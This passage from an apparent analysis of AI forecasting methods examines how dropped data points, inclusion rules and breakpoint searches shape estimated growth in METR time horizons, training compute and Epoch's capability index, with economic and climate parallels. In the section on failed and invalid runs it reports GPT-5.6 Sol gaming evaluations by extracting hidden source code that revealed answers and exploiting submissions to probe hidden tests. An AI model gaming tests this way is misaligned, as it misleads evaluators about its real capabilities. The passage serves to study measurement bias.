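A more plausible reason to remove tasks is that developers may have trained on the public ones. To check whether this mattered, METR (2026) recalculated its horizons in March using only the private tasks, about 85% of the suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, some up and some down. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, then the longest, fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

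Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research engineering. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts at each. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR noted that Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems, and suspected that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. The drop is about three-quarters of a doubling, or roughly three months of progress at METR's doubling time since 2023 (131 days). Because Opus 4.6 would be the last point in a fit ending in March 2026, the choice would affect the forecast's slope as well as its starting level.

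METR also found that improving a model's results on easy tasks can lower its horizon. When it replaced every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had forced the fitted S-curve to fall slowly, so without them it fell more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length. An analyst who discarded a few careless-looking failures on short tasks could therefore lower a strong model's horizon without intending to.

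### Failed and invalid runs

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one scoring rule can change a data point. METR (2026) tested the model in June and found a higher cheating rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

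METR then had three ways to treat those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding invalid runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The remaining runs were not a random sample. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve honestly, discarding those runs removes mostly failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. Counting every cheating run as a failure can make the estimate too short, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

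Adding this one model, dated to the end of June 2026, to the four-model line gives a doubling time of about 154 days if runs with cheating count as failures, 127 days if they are discarded, and 112 days if they count as successes.

METR does not regard any of the three horizons as robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to assess a model's risks. But if a forecaster used the same reasoning to choose the 11.3-hour figure, that figure could not count as evidence that the trend had continued, because the trend would have helped to select it.

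METR also drops failed runs when it measures how long tasks take people, averaging only the successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks had no valid human time, so METR used an expert's estimate. If the people who would have needed longest tended to fail, the recorded times are too short, probably especially for hard tasks. That would lower the measured horizons of recent models and make growth look slower than it was. But in its March analysis, METR identified a bias in the opposite direction, because the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high by chance. The net effect on the slope is unclear.

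### Data that nobody published

Some points are missing because nobody measured them or the results stayed private. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize models whose evaluation bears on risks from AI autonomy. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon.

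This policy protects readers from bad measurements, but it could also affect the estimated growth rate. The newest and strongest models are the hardest to measure because they succeed at most of the available tasks. Leaving them out removes points from the end of the window, where points can strongly affect the fitted slope. If their true horizons were above the trend line, the estimated growth rate will be too low. Omitting models only because METR ran short of staff time should cause less bias. Outsiders cannot always tell why a model was omitted, and some results exist only inside companies, such as those for the unreleased Anthropic models that raised METR's estimate of that company's acceleration.

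Developers may also choose which benchmark scores to publish. To look for signs of this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks for which a leading developer had published at least one score with those for which none had. If companies trained for the benchmarks they report, or reported only flattering results, models should look more capable on the first group. The estimated difference was 0.12 units on their scale, about two and a half months of progress at their growth rate of 0.55 units a year, and was not statistically significant. The test compares whole benchmarks, so it might not detect a company that withheld one disappointing model's results.

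### Reinhart and Rogoff's missing years

An omission that looks minor can become important when combined with another choice, as happened in a dispute over government debt and economic growth. In a 2010 paper, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth in 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009 averaged −0.1% a year when public debt was above 90% of GDP, against about 3% to 4% at lower levels of debt. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper to support spending cuts.

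Herndon, Ash and Pollin recalculated the average from the original spreadsheet in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013). The data contained 110 country-years (one country in one year) with debt above 90%. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out 14 of them: Australia and Canada for 1946–50 and New Zealand for 1946–49. A spreadsheet error then removed 25 more, all from Belgium.

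Reinhart and Rogoff also averaged growth across each country's high-debt years, then weighted all countries equally. Herndon and colleagues instead weighted every country-year equally, and calculated the effect of each choice separately and together.

| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| All data, equal weight for each country-year | 2.2% |
| Selected years left out | 1.9% |
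| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Selected years left out and equal weight for each country | 0.3% |
| The same, plus the spreadsheet and copying errors | −0.1% |

Each choice alone lowered the average by 0.3 percentage points, but together they lowered it by 1.9, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the problem. New Zealand explains most of the difference. Four of its five high-debt years were omitted, and in three of those four its economy grew by between 7.7% and 11.9%. The remaining year was 1951, when the data showed a fall of 7.6%. Once the spreadsheet error had reduced the sample to seven countries, that single year made up a seventh of the average, the same weight as 19 years of British data.

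Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet error but rejected the charge of selective omission. In a statement reproduced by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, they explained that they had only just added New Zealand's data for the years around the war and had not yet checked its quality. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they said they had deliberately left out Spanish data from the 1960s because their sources disagreed. Spain had low debt and fast growth in that decade, so including it would have strengthened their result. They also said that in public they had relied on medians, which are less sensitive than averages to an extreme year.

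The Spanish case makes deliberate cherry-picking less likely, and leaving out unchecked data can be reasonable. But Herndon and colleagues found no explanation in the original work for excluding the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand data. They also noted that the original work included US data for 1946–49, when the American economy shrank in three of the four years. Rapid postwar growth could have been a reason to exclude those years, but the US data should then have been excluded too.

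The corrected average growth rate still depended heavily on New Zealand. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) added New Zealand's data for 1948 and 1949, fixed the errors and kept their equal weighting of countries, but did not add the missing Australian and Canadian years. The average became 2.0% with one historical series for New Zealand and 1.0% with another. The two series differ by a year in their dating of the country's boom and bust in the early 1950s.

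### When leaving a point out is justified

A forecaster should leave out a data point that doesn't measure the quantity being forecast. Results from a task with a faulty scoring program are poor evidence of AI capability, and keeping them just to avoid looking like a cherry-picker would make the growth rate less accurate. But the reason for excluding a point should be one that would also have applied if the point had fallen on the other side of the trend line.

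One way to test a reason for omitting a point is to apply it to every other point. If analysts drop a model because half its tasks have only estimated human times, they should also drop other models with the same problem. They have to look for faults in low scores as well as high ones. Checking only surprisingly high scores for cheating, and never low ones for broken software, will bias the growth rate downwards even if every correction is right. METR looks for faults in both directions. It uses software and human reviewers to screen runs for cheating, and separately checks whether the model had enough computing budget to finish, because too small a budget would make its score too low.

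The forecaster should then publish the fit both with and without the points. METR largely did this when it revised its task suite in January 2026. It removed 15 tasks, explaining that the descriptions were confusing, models could easily exploit the scoring, or the scoring had errors. It remeasured only 14 of its 33 models, and explained that some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major software changes, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. It also published doubling times for both suites. For the period since 2023, these were 165 days with the old suite and 131 with the new one.

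The weak point of METR's revision was its addition of 73 tasks. They had passed its quality checks, but METR acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the faster growth partly reflects a change in what the suite measures. Readers can take that into account because both doubling times are available. The reason for O'Neill and colleagues' exclusion hardly mattered, because their two fits gave similar doubling times of about 7 and 6.8 months. METR's two doubling times differ by 34 days, so a forecaster has to decide which set of tasks better represents the work being forecast.

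## Training compute: growth rates from different years and model lists

A researcher who assembles a new dataset usually picks both a new start date and a new inclusion rule. Several groups have done this for training compute since 2018. The doubling times they found for the years after 2010 range from 3.4 months to more than two years.

Most of these groups state growth as a yearly multiple. If compute doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year, so a doubling time of six months means 4x growth a year.

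### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. The period began with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from September 2012, and its largest run was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017. Those two models alone give almost the same rate, since a 300,000-fold increase over the 61 months between them is 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.35 months.

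*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) counts only 15 models in the list. The post's analysis, headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, describes them as fairly well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it, so a model qualified partly because its compute was high.

OpenAI listed some recent results that used modest compute separately and left them out when calculating the growth rate. One was the June 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its training compute was about 15 times that of AlexNet, which implies a doubling only about every 14 months between the two. Leaving such results out was reasonable in a study of the largest runs, but the resulting rate did not describe AI research in general.

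In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI added results from 1959 to 2012 (ten, by Sevilla and colleagues' count) and found a doubling time of about two years. It aimed to estimate these older values only to within a factor of ten. A tenfold error at one end of the window would be about 3 doublings out of 26, far too little to explain the difference between two years and 3.4 months.

OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

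A 3.4-month doubling time is about 11.5x growth a year. Over five years, compute would grow about 205,000-fold at that rate and about 1,850-fold at 4.5x a year, a difference of roughly 110 times. OpenAI originally published a doubling time of 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Because growth is so fast, changing 3.5 to 3.4 raises the five-year forecast by about 40%.

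### What happened after 2018

Growth in the largest runs slowed around the time OpenAI published its post. Alex Lyzhov (2021) added later models to OpenAI's chart in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Doubling AlphaGo Zero's compute every 3.4 months gives a much larger shortfall: more than 2,000 times by early 2021.

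The criticism depended on uncertain estimates. In the comments on Lyzhov's post, a reader cited an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, which would have roughly fit the trend. Lyzhov's own figure was 2 × 10²³, because he took the number of agents and the training time from a later journal article and thought the earlier calculation had misread a blog post. Correcting a confusion between chips and circuit boards then lowered the figure to 6 × 10²². The highest of these estimates is 40 times the lowest, so whether growth appeared to have stopped by 2019 could depend on one model. Lyzhov's reading was better sourced, and the final correction strengthened his case.

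Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month trend had ended, but his data are a poor guide to the growth rate that replaced it. AlphaGo Zero used far more training compute than other models of its time. Its position at the end of OpenAI's window made the trend line steeper, and Lyzhov's use of it as a starting level made later growth look slower. Sevilla and colleagues note that as late as 2022, Lohn and Musser still projected training costs from the 3.4-month figure and concluded that such growth was unsustainable.

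### Three eras and two groups of models

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. A system had to advance the state of the art and meet at least one other condition, such as more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. Papers from 2020 onwards had had little time to be cited, so the researchers picked those by judgement. They acknowledge that this kind of selection tends to favour large, recent models, and think it lengthens their estimated doubling times.

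They found that compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. Starting the later period in 2012, with AlexNet, changed its doubling time only slightly, to 5.7 months. The choice between these two reasonable start dates hardly mattered because the data included more than 90 models over a decade.

The end date made more difference, as they showed by refitting their own data to roughly OpenAI's period. The last column gives the compute at each end of the fitted line.

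| Period | Models | Doubling time | Fitted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 10¹⁶ to 10²¹ |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 10²³ |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² |

A list with twice as many models as OpenAI's gave nearly the same rate, so the short list was probably not the main reason for OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months. Growth was slower over the full period than in either of its parts because the trend line for the earlier part ends about 20 times higher than the line for the later part begins. A few huge runs, mostly from the AlphaGo family, pulled up the end of the earlier line, while the later period began with many ordinary models. Ending a period at a landmark can therefore produce a fast trend both before and after it. However, the intervals are wide,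 and the one for the earlier period (2.8 to 6.2 months) includes 5.7 months.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred another explanation, that a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, when companies began to spend much more on single projects. They put 16 models in this group and found that its compute doubled every 9.9 months, while compute for the other models kept doubling every 5.7 months.

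The researchers defined the group using a z-value, the number of standard deviations by which the logarithm of a model's compute differs from the average for models published around the same time. Models above 0.76 counted as large-scale. The researchers say they first picked the large models by eye and then chose a threshold to match, so the rule can't serve as independent evidence that two groups exist. The growth rate did not depend much on the threshold, though. In a test on models from 2016 to 2022, lowering it to 0.54 enlarged the group from 20 models to 32 and lengthened its doubling time from 10.3 months to 11.6.

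They also dropped five models with unusually low compute (a z-value below −2), but none with unusually high compute, because they wanted to study the models that pushed the limits. The dropped models were often from new areas such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. Several came late in the window, where removing a low point makes the trend line steeper, although five models out of 123 can't have changed it much.

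When a trend includes only record-setting models, removing a high point also lets in later models that no longer have to beat it. When Sevilla and colleagues tried leaving out AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, the number of record-setting models from 2016 to 2022 rose from seven to nine, and the doubling time fell from 8.5 months to 7.5.

### Epoch AI's 4–5x a year

By 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, more than three times as many as the 2022 study had for the same years. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) gives growth of 4.1x a year for the whole list, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Using only models released after February 2022 gave 4.4x, but that period was so short that the interval, 1.5x to 11.8x, did not rule out even OpenAI's old rate.

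For the largest models, Epoch AI replaced the z-value with a simpler rule, which kept any model that was among the ten largest when it came out. This gave growth of 5.3x a year since 2010, while the old rule would have given 3.7x on the same updated data. After five years, the higher rate gives six times as much compute. Every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gave between 5.15x and 5.44x, so the choice of ten made little difference.

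Growth in the training compute of the largest models had slowed around 2018. Epoch AI put the rate since then at 4.2x a year without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and at 3.3x with them, so these two models change a five-year forecast by a factor of more than three. Epoch AI said it left them out because they were game-playing systems that spent most of their compute simulating games. That reason concerns what the points measure, but it also seems to apply to AlphaStar and to OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and Epoch AI excluded only the two AlphaGo systems. It also published both rates, which was a better safeguard than justifying the exclusion.

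The start date matters most for language models. A single trend line through the ten largest since June 2017, when the Transformer appeared, shows training compute growing about 10x a year. Epoch AI found that growth slowed to 5.0x a year around mid-2020, when language models had caught up with the largest systems of other kinds. A forecast that kept the 2017 start date would have projected the faster catch-up growth into the future. OpenAI's main GPT models alone gave 10.9x a year, but that estimate is based on five models and has an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x.

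Epoch AI checked its summary growth rate of 4–5x per year by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. The table adds OpenAI's rate for comparison.

| Growth rate | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5x a year | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 11.5x a year | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

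This test is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI had already used the later models to arrive at 4–5x. It also reports that data from before GPT-3 alone would have given 3.2x for notable models and 6.9x for the largest, so someone forecasting in 2020 would have had to choose between those rates. From the same starting point, the slower rate would have put Gemini Ultra at about a third of its estimated compute, and the faster one at about five times that estimate.

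The more recent figures, all from Epoch AI, are similar. *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, gives 4.4x a year for notable models since 2010. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives 4.8x a year for the largest models since 2020. In November 2026, *Trends in AI* gave 5x a year since 2020, based on the five largest language models at any given time.

The next table lists the main results. Where a study gave only a doubling time or only a yearly multiple, the other is calculated from it.

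| Study | Period | Models | Inclusion rule | Left out | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2018 | 15 | Well-known results with high compute for their time | Results with modest compute | 3.4 months | 11.5x |
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | 1959–2012 | 10 | Older headline results | None stated | About 2 years | 1.4x |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | 2018–2020 | 7 added | Large, ambitious experiments | None stated | Over 2 years | Under 1.4x |
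| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 1952–2010 | 19 | Notable systems | Very low compute | 21.3 months | 1.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 2010–2022 | 98 | Notable systems | Very low compute | 5.6 months | 4.4x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 2015–2022 | 16 | z-value of 0.76 or more | All smaller models | 9.9 months | 2.3x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–2024 | 333 | Notable models | None stated | 5.9 months | 4.1x |
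| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2018–2024 | Not stated | Ten largest at release | AlphaGo Master and Zero | 5.8 months | 4.2x |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2020–2026 | Not stated | Five largest language models | Other kinds of model | 5.2 months | 5x |

Among the studies of recent growth, the extreme rates come from short lists and windows that begin or end near AlphaGo Zero. The broad lists covering a decade or more give rates of 4.1x to 4.4x. These estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's database grew out of the one Sevilla and colleagues built.

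### When the best model is not the largest

Until 2025, a forecaster could treat the largest training runs and the best models as nearly the same list. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, although neither figure is public. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times more compute than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

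Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training, in which a model that has already learned from a large body of text is trained further on specific skills. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, new post-training methods from late 2024 let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the earlier training. OpenAI was short of time and applied these methods to a smaller model.

The two lists now have very different growth rates. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than 3 times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.6x a year. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest runs grew 5x a year, or about 56-fold in total. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

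Projecting the compute of future leading models from the largest training runs may produce forecasts that are too high. If forecasters look only at the best models, they may conclude that developers can no longer scale up, when developers have chosen to use their compute differently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, including experiments that are not part of any model's final training run.

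A forecaster who switches from the largest runs to the best models partway through a series would create a slowdown that appears in neither list. The gap between the two lists may also close. Epoch AI expected post-training compute to grow enough that GPT-6 would probably use more compute overall than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there appears to be no public estimate of its compute.

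### Missing estimates

Like GPT-6 Astra, the leading closed models of 2026 generally seem to have no public compute estimates. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5x growth a year, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later. A chart of known records would be flat after Grok 4 whether developers had stopped scaling up or had only stopped releasing enough information to estimate their compute.

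Suppose the largest run grows exactly 5x a year from 2020 to 2026, with one record each year, but the 2026 value is secret. A forecaster who enters the 2025 value again for 2026 estimates growth of 4.2x a year. Leaving 2026 blank gives the correct 5x, but only because growth in this example did not change that year, and the forecaster would have no way of knowing if it had slowed.

The bias can also make the trend look too steep. If developers reveal their compute mainly when it is impressively high, smaller recent models will be missing from the data. Epoch AI can infer some missing values from benchmark scores, but this works badly when good models no longer need the most compute.

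Missing values affect growth rates in Epoch AI's data. In an analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth in training compute into faster chips (1.41x a year), more chips (1.69x) and longer training (1.53x). Multiplied together, these rates give about 3.6x a year. For the models with all three values, the product grew by 4.27x a year, close to the 4.17x for training compute measured directly. Epoch AI attributes the lower figure of 3.6x to different models lacking different values. Over five years, growth of 4.27x a year produces more than twice as much compute as growth of 3.6x a year.

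This may explain why forecasters who cite Epoch AI do not all use the same growth rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of an influential AI forecast, uses 3.6x a year for compute and attributes the numbers behind it to Epoch AI. That figure is also the product of separate trends in spending, chip prices and the length of training runs.

A forecaster can avoid some of the secrecy by measuring hardware, which is harder to hide. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the computers that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a site planned for OpenAI in 2026 and finds that the planned site would have about 160 times the computing power, or growth of 3.55x a year. This rate is based on only two points, and it measures how much compute developers could use for training, which may be more than they use.

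As a broader check, Epoch AI's November 2026 figures show that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with 5x a year for the largest training runs. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4x longer each year, which can make up part of the difference, but Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely. Once runs stop getting longer, the largest run can keep growing 5x a year only if its share of the world's AI chips roughly doubles each year.

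## Searching for the date at which a trend changes

The growth rate of training compute has changed several times. Epoch AI dated one slowdown to around 2018 and another, among language models, to mid-2020. An analyst who suspects such a change can choose the breakpoint from knowledge of the field or have a program search for it. A search always produces a best-fitting date, even when the growth rate never changed, so the analyst also needs a way to judge whether the change is real.

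### Fitting two joined lines

The usual method fits two straight lines that meet at the breakpoint. For a candidate date τ, the formula is

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ).

The last term is zero before τ and grows steadily afterwards, so the slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. The slope ratio is (b + c)/b. For each candidate date, the program finds the a, b and c that minimize the sum of squared residuals. It then keeps the date with the smallest sum.

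The next table does this for the six invented readings used earlier (0, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 6), whose true growth rate is one doubling a year throughout.

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Year 1 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Year 2 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Year 3 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.04 |
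| Year 4 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.80 |

The best-fitting date for the change is year 4, after which growth appears to be 1.8 times as fast. But the only reading after year 4 is one doubling too high, so the whole acceleration is measurement error. Analysts usually skip candidate dates near the ends of the window because one or two points there can determine a slope.

A better fit is no evidence of a change by itself, because adding the extra term can never make the fit worse. The standard test compares the improvement with the scatter that remains:

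F = (RSS₀ − RSS₁) / (RSS₁ / (n − 3)),

where RSS₀ is the sum of squared residuals for a single line, RSS₁ is the sum for the two joined lines and n is the number of points. If growth never changed and the analyst fixed the date in advance, F exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of large samples. Small samples need a higher value. For the six readings with a break in year 4, F is 1.14, so nobody should conclude that growth changed.

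### The price of searching

The critical value of 3.84 assumes one test at one date. An analyst who searches many dates picks the one with the largest F, and the largest of many F values is often high by chance. Testing only one date does not avoid the problem if the analyst chose it because the chart shows a bend there.

In 1989, Pierre Perron proposed that US output followed a steady trend apart from rare breaks, such as the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973. Lawrence Christiano argued in *Searching for a Break in GNP* (1992) that the usual p-values overstated the evidence for a break, because economists had chosen the break dates after examining the data. He simulated output histories that had no break, searched each one for its best break date, and compared the results with the result from the real data. On that comparison, the evidence wasn't strong enough to reject a trend without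 a break.

Donald Andrews derived the general correction in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993). His test takes the largest statistic over all candidate dates and compares it with the distribution of that maximum. The table gives the 5% critical values for a change in one coefficient when the search covers the middle 70% of the sample.

| How the analyst got the date | 5% critical value |
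|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 3.84 |
| Searched, as Andrews published it in 1993 | 8.85 |
| Searched, as he corrected it in 2003 | 8.68 |

Someone who searched but still used 3.84 would find a change in roughly a third of series that had none.

Andrews derived his critical values for regressions without a time trend, so they do not apply exactly to growth curves. Searching raises the critical value less for joined lines, because moving the breakpoint by a month barely changes the fit, so tests at neighbouring dates are almost the same. A standard approximation for the maximum of a smooth random curve gives a 5% critical value of about 6.8 when the search covers the middle 80% of a long, evenly spaced series. Using 3.84 instead would give a false alarm about one time in five. For a short or uneven series, simulating the critical value, as Christiano did, is safer.

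The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose growth changed by enough that a test at the right date, chosen in advance, would detect the change 80% of the time. Raising the critical value from 3.84 to 6.8 lowers that rate to roughly 60%. A forecaster can avoid this loss by choosing the date before seeing the data.

### The warming pause that began in 1998

The dispute over a supposed pause in global warming shows how treating a start date as a breakpoint can mislead. The Pacific warming known as El Niño made 1998 exceptionally hot, so a trend line starting that year begins high and rises slowly. In *Climate Change 2013*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed how much the trend depends on the start date by giving warming trends for several 15-year periods.

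| Period | Warming per decade |
|---|---|
| 1995–2009 | 0.13 °C |
| 1996–2010 | 0.14 °C |
| 1997–2011 | 0.07 °C |
| 1998–2012 | 0.05 °C |
| 1951–2012, for comparison | 0.12 °C |

Moving the start date from 1996 to 1998 cut the estimated warming rate by almost two-thirds. The 90% interval for 1998–2012 ran from −0.05 to 0.15 °C per decade, so it included both no warming and the long-run rate.

Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Niamh Cahill reanalysed the temperature records in *Global temperature evolution: recent trends and some pitfalls* (2017). They asked how much short-term trends should vary if warming had been steady since the 1970s, with the usual year-to-year noise from the weather. All the recent variations were within that range, and they concluded that there had been no significant slowdown. One of the pitfalls they described was testing a slow period without accounting for the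 fact that it had been picked because it was slow. They applied the same standard to claims of acceleration and found that the successive heat records of 2014, 2015 and 2016 did not show one either.

A separate trend line starting in 1998 also doesn't have to meet the line for earlier years, so the two can imply that the world's underlying temperature jumped suddenly that year. This is easy to miss on a chart. Requiring the lines to meet rules out such a jump and removes much of the apparent slowdown.

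Removing noise from the data can reveal a change in trend that was previously undetectable. In a 2025 preprint, *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, and found significantly faster warming after 2015. Climate researchers can do this because they have many decades of data and independent measurements of what causes the noise. AI forecasters usually have fewer than 20 record-setting models and no comparable way to remove the effects of chance.

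### Epoch AI's two dates in 2024

Epoch AI searched for a breakpoint in the Epoch Capabilities Index using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set records. It tried 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the range and fitted two joined lines for each. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI reported this in its headline as a 90% acceleration.

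Epoch AI compared the two-piece fit with a single line using AIC and BIC, two scores that fall as the fit gets closer and rise with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The two-piece fit scored lower on both, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. Both scores count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter and add no penalty for having searched for its date.

The published scores give an F of about 10, because the breakpoint reduced the sum of squared residuals for the 17 points by about 42%. If Epoch AI had fixed the date in advance, an F that large would arise by chance in about 0.7% of series without a change. Allowing for the search raises this to roughly 4%, which is probably somewhat too low because it assumes independent errors and record scores are not quite independent. The evidence for a faster rise is therefore fairly good, but far weaker than the ordinary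 test would suggest.

Epoch AI also resampled its models 2,000 times and repeated the search. The two-piece fit beat the single line on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the breakpoint. A forecaster can reasonably say that progress sped up at some time in those 17 months, but the data are too imprecise to support a date as exact as April 2024. On METR's time horizons, Epoch AI dated the change to October 2024 and estimated its size at 40%.

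According to Epoch AI, the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the entire 90% interval for the breakpoint. If scores jumped, a joined fit can easily date the change too early, because it has to start climbing before the jump to reach the higher level. Something else could also have raised the pace earlier, and the search can't distinguish between these explanations.

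A later Epoch AI analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, split the models into reasoning and non-reasoning. It counted every model up to and including GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, except seven named ones, and every model after that as reasoning. It then fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models, starting with o1-mini, and another to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year and non-reasoning models gained 6.

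These lines do not have to meet, so the fit can show a jump as well as a change of slope. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The records then stayed close to a line rising 14 points a year until June 2026, whereas after a jump alone, progress would have returned to its old pace. The current growth rate is therefore based on almost two years of data.

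The earlier rate is much less secure because it depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next record came almost a year later, from Claude 3 Opus, and was only 0.3 points higher. With all ten models, the non-reasoning line rises 6.4 points a year before rounding. Without GPT-4, it rises 10.8 points a year, and the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

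GPT-4 was the strongest model of its time, so leaving it out would hide a real pause. But Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which is wide enough to change the slope considerably. A forecaster who needs only the current pace can use the 14 points a year, but anyone claiming that progress has doubled also needs the earlier rate.

### Anthropic's slope ratios

All of these problems arise in one series that tracks Anthropic's pace in 2026. The company measures its models with the AECI, its internal version of Epoch's index, and has published slope ratios in its system cards, the safety and capability reports released with them. The card for Claude Mythos Preview gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

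One strong model can produce a range that wide. Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.7 included a line fitted to its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year and used eight models. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of schedule. If a second line leaves the first at the breakpoint and runs straight to Mythos Preview, the slope ratio depends on how long it has to climb those 5.8 points:

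| Breakpoint before Mythos Preview | Slope after (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
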